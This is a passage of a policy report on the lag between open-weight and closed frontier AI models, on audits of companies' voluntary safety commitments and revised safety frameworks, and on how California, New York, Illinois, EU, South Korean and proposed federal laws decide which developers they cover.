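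Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, also reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. In 2026, two forum users posted an analysis of about 110 comparisons across 17 benchmarks, separating public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can see, from private ones.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
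| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Forum analysis, 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Forum analysis, 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Intelligence Index, recent leading models at release | 2 to 3.5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Matching the first agent models | 5 to 6 months |
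| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the spread comes from how strictly researchers define catching up. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model could therefore count as having caught up when it was probably still worse. Epoch AI says that requiring a higher score outright would raise the average lag from four months to six.

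Estimates of the lag also differ because Raschka and yaroslavvb measure it on release day, when it is shortest, while Epoch AI averages it over every day. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no other open model beat it, it would have been about 195 days behind just before the release of K3.1 Pro's weights cut the lag to 64 days. The average over those hundred days would be about 145 days, or nearly five months. So lags of two or three months on release day are consistent with an average of four or five months.

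The forum analysis answers yet another question, which is how long a given level of ability stayed exclusive to closed models. Take Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026. Closed models had first done better in August 2025, with GPT-5, so K2.5 was less than six months behind by Epoch AI's way of counting. But it was also the first open model to reach o3's score, and o3 had come out in April 2025. That level had belonged to closed models alone for more than nine months. (DeepSeek's V3.2 had come within a point of it in December.)

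The nine-month figure is the relevant one for designing a trigger because it measures the time between a capability's first appearance and when anyone could download it, whereas Epoch AI's figure measures how out of date the best open model is on an average day.

The difference between public and private benchmarks probably arises because developers can train their models on questions similar to those in a public test, and developers of open models seem to do this more. Epoch AI says its own figure may be too low for the same reason. Private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because testers often ran open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults could lower the scores, and because OpenAI had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark.

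Sources disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. The forum analysis found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, with DeepSeek R1, and has grown since. AISI found that the lag in hacking ability had narrowed since 2025. Cloutier and colleagues think that catch-up time halves with each era, but their three eras include only two halvings. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, and the open models that AISI tested predate the big jump in closed models' hacking ability in April 2026.

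One forecast that extrapolated these trends has already failed. Dborin, in *Prediction*, used the gap on the Intelligence Index to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. The gap in points had also widened. K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index when it came out. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points because Anthropic and others had since released stronger models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies one way closed developers could pull further ahead, which is to train their models continually on feedback from their own users.

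### What distillation contributes

If followers catch up mainly by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, the lag depends on what the leaders sell. Followers can't start distilling a model until it goes on sale, and they can't distil one that nobody outside the company can use.

Nobody has measured how many months distillation saves. Interconnects attributes at most a small part of K3's ability to distillation, and credits Moonshot's data, model design and training methods. Moonshot also says that K3's gains came from the company's own design, while Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling on an industrial scale. All three have an interest in the answer. Anthropic sells the models it says Moonshot distilled, Moonshot is defending its reputation, and Interconnects' main author used to build open models.

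Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 seemed to test whether Chinese developers depended on distillation. Anthropic and other American developers strengthened their defences against it, and from late July until K3.1 Pro appeared in late October, Chinese companies released only smaller, faster models that attracted little notice. In the same months, three American security agencies acted against distillation, Anthropic renewed its accusations, and OpenAI published its first report on countering it. Some observers took the lull as proof that Chinese developers had depended on distillation. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) argued in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that these observers were wrong, because K3.1 Pro appeared despite the new defences.

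Neither inference is strong. Moonshot built K3 before the new defences and trained it further to make K3.1 Pro, so K3.1 Pro isn't evidence of what Chinese developers could have done without earlier distillation. The quiet period is also weak evidence of dependence, at least for Moonshot. The company released K2.5 in January, K2.6 in April, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October, at intervals of 83, 87 and 99 days, so the last interval was the longest by only 12 days.

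How much of the catching up comes from distillation matters for the choice of trigger for safety obligations. If distillation accounts for much of it, a duty on the leading firms to detect and block distillation would lengthen the lag for every follower, including those the law can't reach. The duty would mostly inconvenience customers if distillation accounts for little.

### Models that outsiders can't test

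Nearly all these lags are measured from the day a closed model became available to the public, but the developer had it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They assume that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5, its first model of that class for general use. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that private models may have reached a given score earlier than public ones.

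If Anthropic held back Fable 5.1 for as long as it apparently held back Mythos, it had that ability about 178 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, rather than 64. This is only a guess about one model. Followers also finish training before they release anything, although Moonshot published the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro within two weeks of announcing them. Cloutier and colleagues suggest some readers will argue that American companies spend longer on safety testing. If that is true, the published lags understate those companies' technical lead.

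Lawmakers could use the extra months only if duties begin before release. A requirement to guard a model against theft, or to control how the developer uses it internally, can start when training ends or earlier. A requirement to publish a risk assessment with each new product starts on release day, which leaves only the published lag.

### How long a duty on the leaders covers a capability alone

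Suppose a law binds only the companies that reach a dangerous ability first, and that the ability stays dangerous for two years, until defenders have adapted. If companies the law doesn't cover take two months to match it, the law governs every model with that ability for 8% of that period. The share rises to 21% if they take five months and 38% if they take nine. After that, the law still binds the leaders, but people who want the ability can get it elsewhere.

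These percentages make a duty on the leaders look weaker than it is, because defenders can use the lag, which AISI calls preparation time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before others had a similar model. Fasano and colleagues say this early access uncovered more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A law requiring leading developers to offer such access would give defenders a similar head start every time, even if it bound nobody else.

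The head start may still be too short, because finding a flaw early helps only if the fix reaches users before an attacker can study it. Epoch AI gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

A leaders-only duty also suits some hazards better than others. Only the leaders have the newest abilities for the first few months, so rules about how a laboratory tests an unfamiliar model or uses it internally will keep applying to the right companies. But an ability that became dangerous last year will have spread beyond the leaders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary review of closed models doesn't cover open-weight ones so far.

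A trigger based on distance from the best model would cover the followers only if the allowed distance were large enough. Every lag in the table falls within the one-year limit in *Frontier AI Auditing*, so Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon would all count as frontier developers under it. With a three-month limit, Amazon's Ergo would never have qualified. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have qualified when Moonshot released its weights and stopped qualifying about a month later, while anyone could still download it.

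## Audits of voluntary commitments

Moonshot and Z.ai can now build models only months behind those of the leading developers, but a voluntary promise covers them only if they make it themselves. Since 2023, AI companies have made safety promises to the American, British and South Korean governments, to a Chinese industry body and to the public. Several groups have checked which companies signed, which kept their promises and which rewrote them.

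### What the companies promised

The White House collected its commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Each company made eight promises:

- to have staff and outsiders attack its models in search of dangers, which is known as red-teaming
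- to share information about risks with governments and other companies
- to protect unreleased model weights from theft
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to help people recognise AI-made content
- to report publicly on what its models can and can't do
- to research the risks to society
- to apply AI to major social problems

The companies said they intended to keep these promises until laws covering the same issues came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the promises applied only to new models above a certain level, which the White House changed between rounds. In July 2023 the promises covered models more powerful overall than those already released, such as GPT-4. In September they covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The September wording therefore applies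 to a company that is behind as soon as it improves on its own best model.

The Seoul commitments went further than the White House promises, none of which required a company to stop developing or deploying a model. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France in early 2025. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each framework would set out when a severe risk became intolerable and how the company would stay below that point. A company that couldn't do so would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

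Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, from China. Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese companies 01.AI and Minimax joined later.

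In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to red-team their models, protect data, disclose more about what the models could do and invest in safety research. The audits described below scored other commitments, so they give only indirect evidence on whether the Chinese signatories have kept theirs.

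### Scores on the White House promises

Wang and colleagues broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting disloyal staff. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored the 480 answers separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

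The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' existing business practices fitted the promises better. If so, part of the score measures what the companies would have done anyway.

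The July group also shows how quickly a list of leaders can go out of date. Inflection, one of its seven members, scored 37%. Microsoft had hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, eight months after Inflection signed. Only two of the 16 signatories, Cohere and the British company Stability AI, were based outside the United States. They scored 43% and 37%, slightly below the September average.

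Companies scored lowest on showing that they protect model weights, although theft could give an outsider a frontier model overnight. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but eleven zeros and no full marks can't average more than 21%.) Some of those companies train few models of their own and had little to protect. Others may have good security that they prefer not to describe. The paper counted missing evidence as a failure, although the companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight headings.

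The scoring could also overstate companies' compliance. The average for helping people to recognise AI-made content was 92%, partly because a company that makes no images or audio passed automatically. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

### What became of the Seoul promises

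In February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Some published after the deadline. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework for managing severe risks, according to the evaluator METR's tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung's document covered only AI that runs on its devices, and six had published nothing of the kind.

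| Signatories | Number | Published a framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | 16 | 10 |
| Joined later | 4 | 2 |
| Based in the United States | 11 | 9 |
| Based elsewhere | 9 | 3 |
| Based in China | 3 | 0 |

A signatory's location predicted whether it had published a framework better than its signing date did. Cohere, Naver and G42 were the only signatories outside the United States with a published framework. Mistral, the best-known European developer, had not published one.

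METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 published frameworks. Nine set conditions for halting a model's release and eight set conditions for halting its development, but only six did both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. So fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had written down everything they had promised about halting release and development. METR checked whether each framework had these conditions but did not judge how strict they were.

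At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet done so.

### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the most recent broad assessment, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. They judged the quality of each company's safety practices, so a company could keep all its promises and still get a poor grade. The table shows their results beside the White House scores. An overall score of 4 is an A and 2 is a C.

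| Developer | White House score, 2024 | Signed at Seoul | Overall score, 2026 | Grade for safety framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% | Yes | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Yes | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | No | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes | 0.65 | D |
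| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Yes | 0.33 | F |

The four companies that signed the White House commitments took the top four places. That could mean that the commitments work, or that companies already inclined towards safety were more likely to be approached and to sign. Among the other five, the three that signed at Seoul (Z.ai, xAI and Mistral) averaged 0.62, and the two that didn't (Alibaba and DeepSeek) averaged 0.67. Five companies are too few to prove much, but these results don't support the idea that signing changes how a newcomer behaves.

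None of the three Chinese developers had published a safety framework, and the reviewers attributed their grades largely to Chinese regulation. So a year and a half after the Chinese commitments, domestic regulation seemed to matter more for Alibaba and DeepSeek than anything they had volunteered.

Positions below the top three can change quickly. Between the index's December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Auditors also have to decide which firms to audit. Moonshot released K3 in the same month as the July edition but wasn't among the nine firms assessed.

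### How the leaders rewrote their own frameworks

The *AI Safety Index* also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous levels. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote that each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around" its own safety commitments over the past two years, but it didn't describe the cases. The companies' own documents support ARI's claim clearly for Anthropic, partly for OpenAI and less well for Google DeepMind.

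Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the company's pledge at that time as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophic harm, unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A footnote, in the policy since October 2024, said Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic also made smaller changes. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after missing one deadline by three days. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it stopped requiring them to prevent model theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers at that safeguard level came from many people misusing a model, not from a few employees stealing it.

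On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this pledge with narrower ones. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, since its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but longer studies remained ambiguous. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, one company probably couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report had judged the highest level of security against state-backed thieves "currently not possible". According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

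The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, or stronger ones, and publish regular reports on the risks of its models, some of which outsiders will review. It now promises to delay only in two competitive situations, and only for "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could automate AI research:

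- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

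Neither promise applies if a close rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it doesn't promise to. It argues that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. It concedes that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

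OpenAI kept its rule requiring adequate safeguards before it releases a model with a "high" level of dangerous capability, but in April 2025 it added an exception. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit the exception, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. It did not use the exception in the announcement. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

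OpenAI also moved mass persuasion risk out of the framework and left it to other company policies. To be covered, a danger now had to meet five tests, including that the harm be severe, measurable, and either instantaneous or irreversible.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has two clauses that depend on what other companies do. When deciding whether a model that could help attackers is safe to release, Google DeepMind may consider whether equally capable models with few safeguards are already public, since its own release would then add little risk. It may also consider its security against theft adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. The company argues that some precautions help society only if all relevant developers adopt them.

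Some of Google DeepMind's changes tightened its framework. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes two from April 2026. The company now starts assessing some risks at a lower level of capability, and it raised its security standard for models that people could misuse. The previous version, from September 2025, still had conditions for halting both release and development, according to METR.

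In the version of its framework that METR reviewed, Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. One reading of "uniquely" is that the duty disappears when a rival's model already enables the same attack. A company slightly behind its rivals would then have no duty to stop, although a second source of the same help could still make an attack more likely.

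### A new leader without a promise, an old leader with a weaker one

Voluntary commitments can fail after a change of leader because the new leader never made them. In the previous section's measurements, five companies came closest to the front as newcomers or returned to it. METR's December 2025 lists of White House and Seoul signatories omit three of them, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The other two, xAI and Amazon, signed at Seoul. Signatories may also fail to keep their commitments. Z.ai promised a safety framework in May 2024 and still had none in June 2026, around the time it released GLM-5.2.

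Voluntary commitments can also fail because the old leader loosens its promise when a rival catches up. A company may do this even if it has signed all the commitments offered, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in Washington and Seoul, because keeping the promise is hardest when competition is closest. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* relays the argument that investors and computing suppliers won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns, which puts pressure on even a company that starts out cautious.

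These failures need different remedies. A law enforcing Anthropic's old pledge would have stopped the company from dropping it, but would not have applied to Moonshot. A law requiring every developer above some threshold to write its own framework would cover more newcomers, but would let each company decide how much to promise. Adding signatories to a voluntary list does not stop companies from revising their commitments.

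A newcomer that has promised nothing could also weaken the promises of established companies. Under OpenAI's clause, a competitor that releases a dangerous model without safeguards may give OpenAI grounds to relax its own. Under Anthropic's, a competitor with weak precautions can free Anthropic from its promise to delay. K3 alone would be a poor reason for OpenAI to lower its standards, because K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, but a stronger successor with equally weak safeguards might be a better reason.

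Anthropic's lead condition looks hard to meet. The leading developer has changed so often that a company will rarely have clear evidence that no competitor is close, unless its unreleased models are much further ahead than its public ones.

### What the promises achieved

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that they gave other companies and lawmakers a template. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that the principles behind them informed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic has an interest in that account, but the texts support it. METR sets passages from SB 53 and the EU code beside 12 company frameworks. Both the law and the code call for developers to define levels of dangerous capability, and nine of the frameworks define such levels.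 A law can then impose that duty on companies that never volunteered for it.

Magic, a small American start-up, and Nvidia also joined the Seoul commitments after the summit and published frameworks. xAI signed in May 2024, more than a year before Grok 4 briefly held first place on the Capabilities Index, so in that one case a voluntary commitment already covered the new leader.

The promise had little force, however. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that no procedure linked xAI's thresholds to its release decisions, so crossing one had no automatic consequence. They also observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Some apparently voluntary improvement in 2026 may therefore be preparation for compulsory rules.

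Legislators copied the requirement to publish a framework more readily than the promise to stop. ARI notes that under SB 53, a company can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy. If the law had been in force in 2023, it could have held Anthropic to its pledge only until the company revised its policy.

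## How current laws and bills sort real developers

Legislators copied the duty to publish a safety framework from the companies' own promises, but a law also needs a rule for which developers it covers. California, New York and Illinois have adopted the same rule, while the EU, South Korea and the sponsors of federal proposals have chosen different ones. The choice of rule determines whether a developer like Moonshot has any serious duties.

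### The tests as written

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun training one. A frontier developer is large if it passes the $500 million revenue test. The operation count includes later refinement as well as the original training run, according to the definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces. A developer that uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold. Every frontier developer must report serious accidents, but only large ones must write and follow a safety framework.

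New York adopted the same tests when it amended its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the changes. The original tests used spending on computing instead of revenue. A frontier model had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, and a large developer had to have spent more than $100 million on such models in total. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so a model could pass the compute threshold and still fall below the cost threshold.

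The original law also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million, JD Supra notes. Legislators removed this clause. It would have caught few newcomers, even though distillation is one of the main ways capability passes between companies. A start-up that spent $10 million copying a leader's model would have trained a frontier model but fallen far short of the $100 million total that made a developer large. The clause would mainly have covered big companies that sold small models distilled from their own unreleased ones.

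New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts the state's accredited universities for academic AI research. Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. Its law also requires a yearly outside audit, which no other state does (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed uses the same two tests as California and requires audits from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later.

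The EU AI Act applies its strictest duties on general-purpose models according to a model's capabilities, regardless of the developer's size. Article 51 covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities, though the developer can rebut this, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as subject to these duties, based on criteria such as its benchmark results and its number of business users in the EU.

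South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, bases its safety duties on a compute threshold that the government sets by decree. The threshold is 10^26 operations, and the decree adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how widely its risks could reach. The law also imposes a lighter duty based on the size of the firm, requiring a foreign company to appoint a representative in the country if it meets any one of several revenue or user thresholds.

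In Congress the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the line of 10^26 operations and sorts the developers above it into three tiers:

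- A frontier developer has trained such a model, or begun to. It must publish a report on each new one and tell the government about serious incidents.
- A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the preceding 36 months, counting its affiliates. It must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
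- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. A licensed outside organisation must continually assess whether its precautions are adequate.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes one tier, for developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million training AI models in the past year. ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill.

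None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The FRONTIER Act began as part of the broader Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. One measure in that story would require advanced AI developers to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits, which sounds like the FRONTIER Act. That week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when its unpassed bills will lapse.

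| Law or proposal | Operations used in training | Company test for the heavier duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue last calendar year | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Signed, takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Signed, audits start in 2028 |
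| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, rebuttable | None | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, plus other conditions | None for the safety duties | In force since January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Introduced in July 2026, no floor vote by mid-September |
| ARI's blueprint | At least 10^26 | At least $100 million on training in the past year | Proposal |

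### Six developers, five tests

The next table applies five of these tests to six kinds of developer, as if each test had been in force at the time. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test of $1 billion a year represents a trigger based only on the firm. Several cells are judgements, because developers rarely publish operation counts and much of the public information on private companies' finances comes from the press.

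OpenAI is the established leader, with revenue of about $13 billion in 2025. The heavily funded newcomer is xAI as it stood in July 2025, when Epoch AI roughly estimated that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations, and the press reported that the company was spending around $1 billion a month and had small sales. The company that distils is a hypothetical start-up that uses about 5 × 10^24 operations to train a model on a leader's outputs. JPMorgan Chase, the American bank, represents large companies outside the AI industry. Its chief executive has said that it spends about $2 billion a year on AI.

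| Developer | SB 53, heavier duties | EU presumption | FRONTIER Act, large tier or above | ARI | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, July 2025 | Yes, through an affiliate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot, with K3 | No | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not |
| DeepSeek | Probably not | No for R1, unclear for V4 Pro | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
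| Start-up that distils | No | No | No | No | No |
| JPMorgan Chase | No | No | No | No | No |

All five tests cover OpenAI, but SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint might miss some of its best models, because they attach their duties to models above 10^26 operations even after a company has qualified. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported that outside analysts put recent OpenAI and xAI models above 10^26 operations, so OpenAI is a frontier developer. But Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 took 6 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of its figure for Grok 4. If that is right, GPT-5, which led the Capabilities Index for much of late 2025, was not a frontier model in California, and OpenAI's legal duties about frontier models didn't extend to it. The EU's lower threshold would have covered GPT-5, as would the reports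 that Ball and Ramakrishnan want, which cover any model that a listed company trains, stores or runs.

xAI passes California's revenue test because of a purchase. It bought the social network X in March 2025, and X's advertising sales alone were well over $500 million a year. A laboratory with the same computers and no rich sibling would have escaped the heavier duties while training one of the largest models in the world. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year and planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. A company like that would fail even the FRONTIER Act's revenue test of $50 million, however much it spent. The sponsors could close this gap by dropping the revenue half of the test, since the spending half already spares small firms.

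Moonshot is the hardest case because nobody outside the company knows how many operations it took to train K3. K3 has about 2.8 times as many parameters as Moonshot's previous models. If training compute grew in the same proportion from Epoch AI's estimate for K2.5, K3 took about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU threshold and about a sixth of the American one. This estimate is crude, and it leaves out the extra reinforcement learning in K3.1 Pro, which would also count towards the total. Moonshot's revenue for legal purposes is uncertain too, because Alibaba reported owning about 36% of the company in 2024. If a regulator decided that such a stake amounted to control, Alibaba's revenue would count as Moonshot's.

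SB 53 more clearly misses DeepSeek. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the law's compute threshold, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak (prompt into ignoring their safeguards) than similar American models. DeepSeek's founder also controls a hedge fund, so the affiliate clause could count the fund's fees toward DeepSeek's revenue, but that matters only if DeepSeek trains a model above the compute threshold.

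The hypothetical start-up and JPMorgan have identical rows in the table, but that result is appropriate only for the bank. The start-up might have a model nearly as dangerous as the leader's, and no test that counts only the start-up's own computing operations, revenue or spending could be used to identify it. The European Commission could still designate the model if someone noticed its capabilities.

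Different tests exclude JPMorgan for different reasons. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on any AI development, so the bank probably meets both of the bill's financial thresholds and is excluded only because it hasn't trained a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude it by counting only research on broadly capable AI. A test based on revenue alone would cover JPMorgan and every other big company.

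A bank could still come under some of these laws by accident. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require that the developer itself has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The Illinois text and the FRONTIER Act are drafted less carefully and count the original training run together with later fine-tuning. On a literal reading, a bank that downloaded a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it for its own staff might become a large frontier developer, because its revenue is already far over the revenue threshold. Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether New York's RAISE Act covers them.

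The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations produces a different kind of false positive. Mistral Large 2 exceeds it, having used about as much computing as GPT-4, although Mistral's models were well behind the best. Mistral could use that gap to rebut the presumption. The 10^26 threshold avoids this problem for now because it covers almost no one except the biggest spenders.

Joining two tests with "or" does little to widen coverage unless they measure different things, such as computing and research spending, which can cover different companies. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly defined a frontier model as one that takes more than 10^26 operations or costs more than $100 million in computing. At Heim and Koessler's prices, nearly every model that meets the cost test also meets the compute test.

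### Powers to stop a dangerous model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Of the American provisions here, this is the closest to a capability trigger, because the Secretary has to find a danger. But the power covers only frontier models, so the Secretary couldn't use it against a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations that could do the same harm.

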